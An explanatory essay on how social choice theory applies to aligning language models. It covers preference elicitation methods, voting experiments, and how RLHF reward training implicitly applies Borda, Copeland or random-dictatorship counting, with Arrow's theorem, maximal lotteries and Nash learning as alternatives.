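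A small case shows the problem. Imagine that responses differ only in length and in how firmly they take a position. In one town, half the people want firm answers, half want hedged ones, and nobody cares about length. In another town, half want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody cares about firmness. The organiser has two questions to ask:

| What the voter wants | Firm and long, or hedged and short? | Firm and short, or hedged and long? |
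|---|---|---|
| Firm | Firm and long | Firm and short |
| Hedged | Hedged and short | Hedged and long |
| Long | Firm and long | Hedged and long |
| Short | Hedged and short | Firm and short |

Both questions split both towns 50–50, so if each person answers only one, the organiser cannot tell whether a very firm chatbot would divide a town or leave it indifferent. If each person answers both, the organiser can tell, because people in the first town choose the firm answer twice or never, while people in the second choose it exactly once.

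The general result has the same form. Let $q$ be the difference between the two responses in a comparison, pointing in a random direction, and let $b$ be 1 if the voter picks the first response and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}[b_1 q_1] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\theta\theta^\top] = \frac{1}{c^2}\,\mathbb{E}[b_1 b_2\, q_1 q_2^\top]$$

where $c$ depends only on how many numbers describe a response. The left-hand formula gives the average voter's tastes, which are enough to find the response with the highest average satisfaction. It needs one answer per person. The right-hand formula gives the information needed to calculate how widely satisfaction varies, and it multiplies two answers from the same person. Ge and colleagues also prove that two comparisons per voter are enough to recover the entire distribution of tastes, given enough voters. A single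 question will do it if voters report only strong preferences.

The organiser has to record which answers came from the same person. Ge and colleagues note that datasets used to train AI systems typically leave this out, so a developer may have paid for two or more answers per person without keeping the record that links them, which is needed to make the extra answers useful.

The proof also rests on strong assumptions. A voter's satisfaction with a response has to be the sum of their satisfaction with each of its qualities, and the organiser must be able to produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen way. The model also gives every voter's tastes the same total strength, so two comparisons can show what people disagree about but not whether one person cares more than another about the whole subject.

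Even the result about averages depends on these assumptions. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), anonymous comparisons cannot be used to learn people's average satisfaction when their preferences differ. This applies to the Bradley–Terry model, where the chance of winning does not rise in a straight line with the gap in scores, so the share of wins is a distorted measure of how strong people's preferences are.

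There are simpler ways to detect indifference than a second comparison, such as adding a third answer, "no preference". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises an argument for three-way answers, which is that two-way choices can mix the preferences of different groups so that they cannot be separated. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats indifference hidden by a forced choice as a possible source of apparent disagreement, alongside lasting differences between people. Halpern and colleagues describe two other possibilities, which are having voters pick the best of three responses and measuring how long they take to decide. Timing requires no extra work from voters, but a slow answer may only mean that the voter reads slowly.

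### Paying for votes with credits

A point budget lets voters show directly how strongly they feel. In the simplest version, each voter divides 100 points among the options as they like. But a voter who wants to influence the result should usually put all 100 on one option, even if they care almost as much about a second. Their ballot then shows no support for the second option.

Quadratic voting makes each additional vote for the same option cost more credits than the last. Casting $v$ votes for an option costs $v^2$ credits. Two votes cost 4 credits and five cost 25, so a voter with 100 credits can cast ten votes for one option or five for each of four. The fifth vote for an option costs 9 credits and the tenth costs 19.

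If a voter values one vote for option $i$ at $u_i$, the best use of the credits is the set of votes that maximises

$$\sum_i u_i v_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i v_i^2 = 100$$

The solution makes each $v_i$ proportional to $u_i$. A voter who cares about two options in the ratio 3 to 4 should buy six votes for one and eight for the other, which costs 36 + 64 = 100 credits. With ordinary points, the same voter would put all of them on the second option. This reasoning depends on a vote being equally likely to matter wherever the voter uses it.

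Quadratic voting also limits how far a few committed people can outvote everyone else. If voters can support or oppose each of four proposals, a person who cares about only one can cast ten votes on it, while a person who cares equally about all four can cast five on each. Two people who spread their votes evenly can therefore cancel one who puts them all on a single proposal. That would take four people with ordinary points, since each would put 25 points against the other voter's 100, and only one person if everyone had one vote per proposal.

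Everyone gets the same number of credits, however, so the ballot still can't show who cares more overall. If the organiser adds three more proposals that matter to disabled users, those users have to spread their credits more thinly, while people with a single concern do not. People also have a reason to open several accounts, because each extra vote from the same account takes more credits than the last.

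### The Inclusive.AI experiment

Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, in *Inclusive.AI*, tested quadratic voting on a question about AI. Their 183 participants were people with visual impairments and people from the Global South. Half lived in the United States and half in countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. The subject was stereotyping by DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, when a user asks for a picture of a nurse helping a CEO. After talking to a chatbot and to each other, participants voted on four options:

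1. Keep the current model.
2. Use additional information about the user.
3. Track the user's preferences and apply them.
4. Add specific flags or tags to requests.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions, with 44 to 47 people in each. Some people used quadratic voting, and others used a method the researchers call ranked voting or weighted ranking. In both methods, voters divided tokens among the options. Within each method, either everyone had the same number of tokens or 20% of the voters held 80% of them, as early adopters of an online project might.

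Sharma and colleagues report that different designs produced different winners. But in their table of how people divided their tokens, option 3 comes first in every condition:

| Condition | Voters | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal power | 26 | 16.3% | 16.0% | 32.2% | 25.8% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9.0% | 14.9% | 33.6% | 26.5% |
| Ranked, equal power | 27 | 14.8% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 21.0% |
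| Ranked, 20/80 | 25 | 11.3% | 28.0% | 30.1% | 23.4% |

Both can be true, because these averages are not the official count. The table covers 102 people, the size of the experiment's first round, and leaves out the 81 in the second. It also weights everyone equally, but in the 20/80 conditions each large holder had 16 times as many tokens as each other participant.

That weighting could have a large effect. Suppose that in the ranked 20/80 condition the five large holders gave 40% of their tokens to option 2 and 20% to option 3, while the other 20 voters gave them 25% and 32.5%. With these invented figures, the averages across the 25 voters are 28% and 30%, almost exactly as in the table, but option 2 receives 37% of all tokens and option 3 receives 22.5%.

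Quadratic voting can also make the average and the count produce different winners. Four people who each spend 25 credits on an option give it five votes each, or 20 in total, while one person who spends 100 credits gives it only ten. An option with broad, mild support can therefore win even if it receives fewer credits than another option.

Neither explanation works for ranked voting with equal power, where option 3 must have won the first round if tokens counted one for one. The main text doesn't list the winner in each condition, and the shares in each row add up to only 84% to 93%, so some tokens are unaccounted for. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a design can change the winner, but weak evidence that it changed what people wanted most. The clearest difference in the table is in second place, which went to option 2 under ranked voting and option 4 under quadratic voting.

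The significance tests fit this reading. They compare how people divided their tokens and don't measure which option won. Quadratic voters gave option 2 about 11 percentage points less than ranked voters did. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.022), meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if the method made no difference. Whether voters had equal or unequal power made no detectable difference (p = 0.63). When the researchers allowed the effect of the method to depend on the distribution of power, the method was no longer significant either (p = 0.107). The degrees of freedom in these tests correspond to 102 people, so the tests too appear to cover only the first round. For blind participants, the researchers describe an effect of voting power as significant at p = 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

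Participants also rated how democratic the process felt, and quadratic voting with equal power scored best overall. On a five-point scale, quadratic voters rated the process 0.39 points fairer than ranked voters did (p = 0.037). People with equal power rated the process higher on electoral democracy and were much less worried about unexpected outcomes. The combination scored especially well on whether it gave people a meaningful voice.

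But quadratic voters gave lower ratings for participatory democracy and civil liberties. There were 23 ratings, so for each factor about one would pass the 5% threshold by chance. For some ratings, such as how decisive the process was, the published coefficient has the opposite sign from the one the text describes. Equal power has more consistent support and is easier to explain to voters than quadratic voting.

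### Rating the reasons as well as the responses

Hitzig and colleagues designed CoVal to collect people's reasons for preferring a response. After ranking four responses to a prompt, each participant rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from -10 to 10. The sign showed whether a response should meet the criterion or avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. OpenAI used the rankings separately to inform changes to its Model Spec.

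The researchers used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained, including the ones participants had written themselves. They then scored a response $y$ by adding up the criteria it met:

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{S_{\max}} \sum_{j\ \text{met by}\ y} \bar r_j \, n_j^{1/4}$$

Here $\bar r_j$ is the average rating of criterion $j$, $n_j$ is the number of people who rated it, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest score a response could achieve. The fourth root gives only slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated. A criterion with 16 ratings counts twice as much as one with a single rating and the same average.

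This gives written-in criteria surprising influence. Only the person who wrote each one rated it, so one person who gave their own criterion 10 added as much to the score as 16 people who gave another criterion an average of 5. Averaging also hides disagreement, much as a single comparison does. A criterion that half the participants rate 10 and half rate -10 averages zero, the same as one nobody cares about. The full dataset keeps the individual ratings, though, so an organiser can look for such splits before using the score.

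A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt. A response's score is the share of these criteria it meets. The researchers warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

The researchers recruited 982 people to test the scores, of whom 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. Each person ranked three responses to each of up to 20 prompts, from a set of 140. The responses were the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be generally clearer and more helpful. People preferred the response with the higher score in just over 60% of individual choices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one order for each prompt, the CoVal-full scores matched this order on 75% of pairs and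 the CoVal-core scores on 76%.

A group's majority choice is easier to predict than an individual's choice. If 60 of 100 people prefer a response, correctly predicting the majority's choice still gets the other 40 people wrong. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that CoVal is right about a particular user's preference three times out of four.

On the original four responses, CoVal-full agreed with the crowd only 61% of the time and CoVal-core only 58%, even though the criteria came from the same people who had ranked those responses. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two tests directly because the responses differed so much. But the lower figures are still a reason for doubt, because the follow-up used a narrow set of responses, including one written with the criteria in mind.

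CoVal is more useful for diagnosing a disagreement than for settling it. In one test, a parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One of OpenAI's models lost points for not encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. Anyone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't promote that as a norm can delete the criterion and see whether the models' ranking changes.

### Asking which value is wiser

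Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, changed the question more radically by asking people which of two values was wiser in a given context. They combined the answers into what they call a moral graph. They chose this method over counting which values were most popular because people live in different circumstances and learn over time.

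The process has four steps:

1. A participant chooses a difficult question that a user might put to a chatbot. In the trial, the choices were a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and a request to describe the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviews the participant about what they would pay attention to when answering. It turns the conversation into a "values card", which the participant can correct. Someone who starts with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder" has to explain what they have paid attention to in choices of their own.
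3. GPT-4 writes short stories in which a person moves from one value to another. Participants read three of them and say whether the person became wiser, with "not sure" as a possible answer.
4. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context.

The researchers then rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm originally used to rank web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that many arrows point to. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, some of the support for A passes to D, whereas a simple count would treat those votes separately.

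The contexts could help with the dispute between options A and B in the example. Voters might agree that saying where the evidence points is wiser when the evidence is strong, and that setting out both sides is wiser when the dispute is about priorities. A ballot with one question for all political disputes can't record this agreement.

In a trial with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, the median participant took 15 minutes. The trial produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, where the arrows led back to their starting point. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, 89% thought their value was placed fairly, and about 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two votes on Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with each other's statements, and their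 own process scored higher on every question about legitimacy.

The graph was meant to bring out relevant experience without anyone having to choose experts in advance. The test case was "Informed Autonomy", the value that participants who had had or considered an abortion expressed most often. As more votes came in, it rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a direct count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

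The stories are the weak point, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom and included no argument against it. A participant who agreed may have been judging the value or the storytelling. The researchers acknowledge the risk of bias from the model and suggest using real accounts of people changing their minds. An organiser could also show half the voters a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If majorities call both changes wise, the organiser can learn little about the values from the votes.

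### Asking the same people again

All these ballots rely on people giving much the same answer from one day to the next. OpenAI's grant teams had already noticed that opinions changed from day to day, and Boerstler and colleagues measured how often this happens. They asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of those pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and facts in a different order. After dropping people who had answered fewer than 300 questions, the researchers analyzed the answers of 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

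On uncontroversial pairs, people made the same choice about 99% of the time. On controversial ones, they departed from their usual choice roughly 10% to 18% of the time across the two studies, and 12% to 14% of the time for the three controversial pairs in the larger study. Someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

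The researchers also trained a statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs, only somewhat more than the 73% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement came from the method, since models trained on a perfectly consistent rule agreed on only 89%.

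This matters a good deal in a close vote. Suppose 51 of the 100 voters in the example usually choose A and 49 usually choose B, and each independently departs from their usual choice 14% of the time. On any given day, B would have about a 36% chance of winning and about an 11% chance of tying, even though the voters and their settled views were the same. In a larger vote these departures mostly cancel out, so a clear majority would survive them.

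Many people who change their answers seem to be close to indifferent rather than careless. On one controversial pair, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. People were also less consistent when their other answers suggested that they valued the two patients almost equally. The study was small, however, and concerned kidney patients rather than chatbots.

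Repeating a few comparisons with the two sides swapped adds under a minute to almost any ballot if the options are short, and it helps separate indifferent voters from committed ones. Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, but this calls for caution, because if the people who waver are those who find the choice hard, removing them will make the public look more sharply divided than it is.

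## Counting the ballots

Once the 100 voters have handed in their rankings, the developer needs a counting rule to determine which option won. Several reasonable rules produce different winners from the same ballots.

### One set of ballots, three winners

| Counting rule | How it works | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Count first choices | 33 | 31 | 36 | C |
| Borda | Give an option one point for each option ranked below it | 102 | 113 | 85 | B |
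| Elimination | Drop the option with the fewest first choices, pass its ballots to the next choice, repeat | 51 | out | 49 | A |
| Copeland | Count the head-to-head majorities an option wins | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |

The Copeland row comes from three head-to-head contests. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, and B beats C by 64 to 36. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others head to head.

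Plurality counts only first choices, so the option with the most first-choice supporters wins. Here that is C, the chatbot with opinions, even though 51 voters rank it last and it loses to each of the other options in a head-to-head vote.

Borda rewards options that are broadly acceptable. Only 18 voters rank B last, compared with 31 for A, so B earns points on most ballots. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. They also report the classic complaint that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The rule is therefore likely to favour a chatbot that never takes a position.

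Under elimination (also called instant-runoff voting), an option needs enough first choices to survive each round. B has the fewest last places but is eliminated first because it has two fewer first choices than A. Of B's 31 ballots, 18 then pass to A and 13 to C. Copeland counts majority wins regardless of their size, so A's two-vote victories count as much as B's 28-vote victory over C.

Plurality and Borda differ only in what a second place is worth. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, describe the family of positional scoring rules, in which a first place earns 1 point, a last place earns 0, and the places between earn something in between. With three options, let a second place earn $s$. The totals are

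$$A = 33 + 36s, \qquad B = 31 + 51s, \qquad C = 36 + 13s$$

Plurality sets $s = 0$ and Borda sets $s = \tfrac12$. C wins if $s$ is below about 0.130, B wins if it is above about 0.133, and A wins only between those values. The developer can't determine from the ballots how much a second place should be worth.

### Why reward training ranks by Borda score

In an idealised case, a developer who trains a reward model on the comparisons is still choosing a voting rule, the Borda count.

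The link is easier to see if the Borda score is written as a win rate. B's 113 points are the 49 votes it gets against A plus the 64 it gets against C, which is 56.5% of the 200 votes in those two contests. A's win rate is 51% and C's is 42.5%. An option's Borda score therefore measures how often a random voter prefers it to a random other option on the list.

Now suppose the developer collects every voter's preference on every pair and lets the reward model give each option any score it likes. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of voters who prefer $y$ to $z$, and write the Bradley–Terry prediction given earlier as $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$, with $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Training chooses the scores $r$ that minimise

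$$L(r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs } y,z} \Big[P(y \succ z)\log \sigma(r(y)-r(z)) + P(z \succ y)\log \sigma(r(z)-r(y))\Big]$$

1. Raise one option's score slightly and see how the loss changes. The derivative is the predicted share minus the actual share, added up over the option's opponents:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = \sum_{z \neq y} \Big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\Big]$$

2. At the best fit this derivative is zero for every option, so each option's predicted shares add up to its actual shares:

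$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma(r(y)-r(z)) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

The right-hand side is the option's Borda score divided by the number of voters.

3. Add ½ to both sides, as if each option also fought a tied contest with itself. The left-hand side becomes $g(r(y))$, where $g(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$ now runs over the whole list and is the same function for every option.

4. Since $\sigma$ always rises, so does $g$. An option with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher $r$, and the reverse.

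In the example, the best fit gives B a score of about 0.17, A about 0.03 and C about −0.20. Its predictions are wrong for every pair:

| Pair | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 46% |
| A over C | 51% | 56% |
| B over C | 64% | 59% |

The reward model's errors cancel out in each option's average win rate. It predicts that B will get 54% against A and 59% against C, which averages to 56.5%, exactly B's real win rate. But it predicts the wrong winner in the closest contest, between A and B. When the developer trains a language model on these scores, B gains the most probability relative to the language model's earlier behaviour, although a majority prefers A.

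Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results.

### Where real training departs from Borda

The derivation requires every pair to count equally. If developers sample some pairs more often, the weights in the sums change, which can change the ranking. The derivation also assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model has to score responses nobody has compared, so it uses one set of parameters for all responses, and adjusting the score of one changes the scores of others.

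This can violate even unanimity, the condition that if everyone prefers one response to another, the first should score higher. For example, a reward model that scores responses only by their length will learn to favour short answers if those win most comparisons. If everyone prefers the longer of two answers about medication because it includes a warning, the model will still score the shorter one higher.

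*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a reward model that adds up weighted features of a response can learn to rank two responses in the wrong order even when everyone agrees which is better. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended this result to richer models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the proof, which uses six responses in two groups of three. Two of the responses differ so slightly in their features that their order hardly affects the total loss, and training gets that order wrong in order to fit larger differences elsewhere. This is a worst case, and few real comparisons are unanimous, but every standard voting rule would preserve a unanimous preference. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that reweighting the comparisons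 can restore agreement with both unanimous and majority preferences.

Many developers also ask several people about each pair before training and keep only the majority's answer, treating disagreement as noise. The derivation still works, but every $P(y \succ z)$ is now 1 or 0, so the sum in step 2 counts the contests an option wins, which is its Copeland score. In the example, A has two wins, B one and C none, so the reward model ranks A first.

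A step that looks like data cleaning has changed the winner from B to A and removed the difference between a 51–49 result and a 64–36 one. This is a sensible correction if the minority misread the question, but it discards their views if they really disagree.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities and elects Condorcet winners when only one person judges each pair. The recorded "majority" on each pair is then a single person's choice, so the proof is less reassuring for a divided public, where that person may disagree with most others.

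### When majorities go in a circle

Electing the Condorcet winner is an attractive principle, but some ballots have no such winner. Suppose a different group of 100 people ranks the same three options like this:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 32 | C | A | B |

Here A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. Each voter has a consistent order, but the majorities form a loop called a Condorcet cycle. Copeland gives a three-way tie. Plurality, Borda and elimination all choose A, although 65 of the 100 voters prefer C to A.

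No single set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because the scores would have to satisfy A > B > C > A. The reward model still produces a ranking, and the choice of comparisons can determine it. If the developer leaves out C against A, A ranks first. Leaving out A against B puts B first, and leaving out B against C puts C first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses such a cycle to show how RLHF's solution depends on which comparisons are in the data.

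It is harder to say how often this happens. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can represent the majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They also show that, with at least three voters, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty very quickly as the number of responses grows, while the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero. With three voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ responses, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it.

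These results assume that each voter's ranking is an independent random draw, with some responses more likely to rank high than others. They also assume a fixed number of voters and a list of responses that grows without limit. A public vote usually has hundreds of voters and a handful of options. People's political views are also far from independent draws, since someone who dislikes one opinionated answer probably dislikes the next. A cycle among the 40th, 41st and 42nd best responses does no harm. Liu and colleagues give a good reason to check for cycles in long lists of generated responses, but their theorem doesn't show that a vote on three written rules will produce one.

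### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond any particular rule. Conitzer and colleagues set out what he asked of a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- It works for any rankings the voters might hand in.
- It produces a complete and consistent order, so if A ranks above B and B above C, A ranks above C.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
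- The collective order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two. Arrow called this independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose every preference becomes the group's preference whatever anyone else wants.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Voting rules usually violate the fourth condition. In the first example, Borda ranks B ahead of A. If the developer removes C, which finished last, the same voters give A 51 points and B 49, so the winner depends on whether C is on the ballot.

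A better way of counting the ballots can't fix this. Because the preferences form a cycle, removing a losing option can change the result under any rule that picks one winner and follows the majority when only two options are left. If the rule picks A, removing B makes C the winner, by 65 to 35. If it picks B, removing C makes A the winner. If it picks C, removing A makes B the winner.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. He argues that under any voting rule that meets Arrow's other conditions, a single rater decides the outcome, so no unique voting rule can align AI systems while respecting democratic norms. Two companies could recruit raters with the same views, count their votes differently and end up with different models. Mishra wants developers to state their voting rule in each model's documentation or, preferably, to agree on a shared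 rule.

He is right that there is no unique rule, as the 100 voters illustrate, but it doesn't follow that there is no democratic rule. Countries choose governments by plurality or elimination, which both break Arrow's fourth condition, and few people consider those elections dictatorial. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson from the decades of work since Arrow, which is to relax independence of irrelevant alternatives and choose among the many rules this allows.

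Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, call it naive to read Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input is untenable. They argue that which properties are worth having depends on the decision. They add that RLHF differs from an election because the options are endless, each rater sees only a few, and the aim is to score responses nobody has voted on rather than pick one winner. Arrow's theorem assumes full rankings of a fixed list, so it needs adapting before it applies to RLHF.

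In an election, the law determines who may stand, so a voting rule that lets minor candidates affect the result does limited damage. In RLHF, the candidates are whatever responses the model happened to generate, so without independence, an accident of sampling can change the winner. A developer therefore has more reason than an election official to worry about independence, the fourth condition.

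Mishra also relies on the economist Amartya Sen's theorem that following unanimous preferences can conflict with letting even two people each decide one private matter. He concludes that any model trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. His example doesn't show the conflict. One rater most wants a chatbot to say that a party's agenda is complicated, then that the party is fascist, and last that it is not fascist. The other ranks "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" last. Both prefer "complicated" to "fascist", and the second rater is supposed to decide between "complicated" and "not fascist", so "not fascist" wins without contradiction.

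Sen's theorem holds for other rankings, but how much it matters here depends on whether one answer has to serve everybody. If a preference is private, such as avoiding certain language in one's own conversations, the developer can offer a setting instead of putting it to a vote. Mishra's own suggestion of aligning models with particular groups follows the same logic.

### Letting chance decide

In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) respond to Arrow differently. They allow the outcome to be a lottery or any other mixture of the options, and they let the collective preference contain cycles. Only one rule that treats all voters alike then meets Arrow's remaining conditions, and its best outcome is called a maximal lottery.

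To compare two lotteries, draw an option from each and ask a randomly chosen voter which they prefer. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery can beat in this contest. If $M_{ij}$ is the number of voters who prefer option $i$ to option $j$ minus the number who prefer $j$ to $i$, the probabilities $p_i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every option } j$$

In the cycle, A leads B by 34 votes, B leads C by 36 and C leads A by 30. With three options in a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives A 36%, B 30% and C 34%. Against an opponent who always plays A, B loses by 34 and C wins by 30, so the lottery's average margin is 0.30 × (−34) + 0.34 × 30 = 0. The average is also zero against B and against C, so no fixed choice beats the lottery, just as no fixed move beats a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses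 at random.

The lottery also changes only slightly when the votes in the cycle change slightly. A has 102 Borda points there and B has 101. If one voter who ranks A, B, C swaps the first two, B takes the lead, and a developer who always uses the Borda winner has to change every answer. The same swap changes each option's probability in the maximal lottery by less than two percentage points.

If there is a Condorcet winner, however, the lottery gives it 100%. The original 100 voters would get A every time, and the 49 who prefer B to A would never get B. If two voters switched from A to B, the result would change from always A to always B. A maximal lottery handles cycles, but it doesn't solve the separate problem of dividing influence fairly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method for aligning a model in proportion to the population's preferences.

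### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback is the counterpart of maximal lotteries in training. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it as an alternative to scoring responses one at a time:

1. The developer trains a preference model that reads two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. It can represent a cycle because it never has to place all responses on one scale.
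2. The language model plays against another version of itself. Both answer the same prompt, and training favours the one whose answer the preference model expects people to choose.
3. Training continues towards a point at which no other model could expect to win more than half the time.

In symbols, if $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers a response from model $\pi$ to one from model $\pi'$, the target is

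$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that, for one prompt and a finite list of responses, the equilibrium is exactly the maximal lottery. In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour, as in RLHF, which moves the result away from the pure lottery.

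Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by prompting it to name a favourite colour. They invented five voters, two who ranked the colours red, green, blue and three who ranked them blue, red, green. From these rankings they generated 2,048 comparisons, then trained one copy of the model by RLHF and another by a self-play method related to Nash learning. The RLHF model output red almost every time, in line with the Borda count, which gives red 7 points and blue 6. The self-play model output blue, the first choice of three of the five voters.

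When the researchers took green off the list, the RLHF model switched to blue, the kind of change that Arrow's fourth condition is meant to rule out. The self-play model stayed with blue. In a third test, three voters' preferences formed a perfect cycle. The self-play model named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model named green every time, though the preferences did not favour it.

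The experiment confirms that the mathematical result holds in a real training run. It used simulated voters and three one-word answers, so it provides little evidence about essays on rent control, where the preference model has to generalise to responses nobody has compared. If the preference model is wrong by two points about A and B, Nash learning will give everyone the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues see a benefit for minorities in Nash learning, because it gives varied answers exactly when no Condorcet winner exists, whereas RLHF pushed to its limit tends to settle on a single answer. If no contests are tied, a varied result includes at least three responses. But this protection only applies when majority preferences form a cycle. A minority of 49% that loses every contest gets no protection, while a much smaller group may do well if its favourite response is part of a cycle.

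### Should a chatbot answer by lottery?

Language models already choose their words partly at random, so a lottery over answers would need no new mechanism. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may even be unfair, since any one answer leaves out considerations that matter to somebody. When majority preferences form a cycle, there is also a majority that prefers a particular alternative to whichever answer is fixed.

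But a person asking a chatbot a question sees only one draw from the mixture. Brandl and Brandt illustrate their rule with 100 delegates who must split a budget between education, transport, health and the military. The rule combines three of their four proposals in the proportions 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and everyone gets the same blended budget. With a chatbot, one user hears where the evidence points, another hears both sides and a third hears the chatbot's opinion. The mixture exists only across all users, and none of them can check it. A user who dislikes an answer can also ask again until they get one they prefer.

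Choosing by lottery seems easiest to defend when all the options are acceptable and the stakes for each user are low, as with the order in which a chatbot presents two sides. It is much harder to defend for a rule about medical advice, where people in the same position have a claim to the same treatment. A lottery also can't determine whether a factual statement is true.

For controversial questions, Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead use a rule that picks several winners and combine them into one response listing, say, three typical answers. Everyone then sees the range of views. In the running example, though, that response is much like option B, which 18 of the 100 voters rank last, so a developer who turns every disagreement into a list is taking a side in that dispute.

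### The rule hidden in pooled feedback

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find a lottery inside RLHF itself. Their method is to look past a model's parameters and measure what its choices do for people. Suppose that in question $z$ the model must choose between two responses. Let $\alpha_z$ list how the responses differ in the qualities people care about, and let $p_z$ be the chance that the model picks the first. The model's *impact* is the average

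$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z - \tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big]$$

If $\theta_n$ measures how much person $n$ wants each quality, then $\theta_n \cdot \psi$ is that person's benefit from the model compared with a coin toss between the two responses. Two models with the same impact $\psi$ are therefore equally good for each person, even if they answer some questions differently.

The main finding about RLHF is that pooling everyone's comparisons has the same effect as randomly picking, for each question, one of the people who labelled it and following their choice. If labellers make no errors and each labeller's chance of being picked is the same for every question, this is a *random dictatorship*, in which one person chosen by lot decides the outcome.

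This is consistent with the Borda result, since both follow from the equation in step 2 of the derivation. In the table of predictions, the fitted model chooses B over A 54% of the time, compared with 49% for a random voter, and B over C 59% of the time, compared with 64%. The errors cancel, so B wins 56.5% of its contests either way. A language model that answers with these probabilities has the same overall effect as consulting a random voter. A language model that always gives the highest-scoring response gives everyone B, the Borda winner. The two cases use the same comparisons and reward model, and differ only in how hard the developer pushes the language model towards high scores.

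The random draw also makes it easier to see how power is distributed. A labeller who supplies a tenth of the comparisons on a topic is the dictator for that topic a tenth of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that developers already set these weights when they choose labellers, usually without treating the weights as votes.

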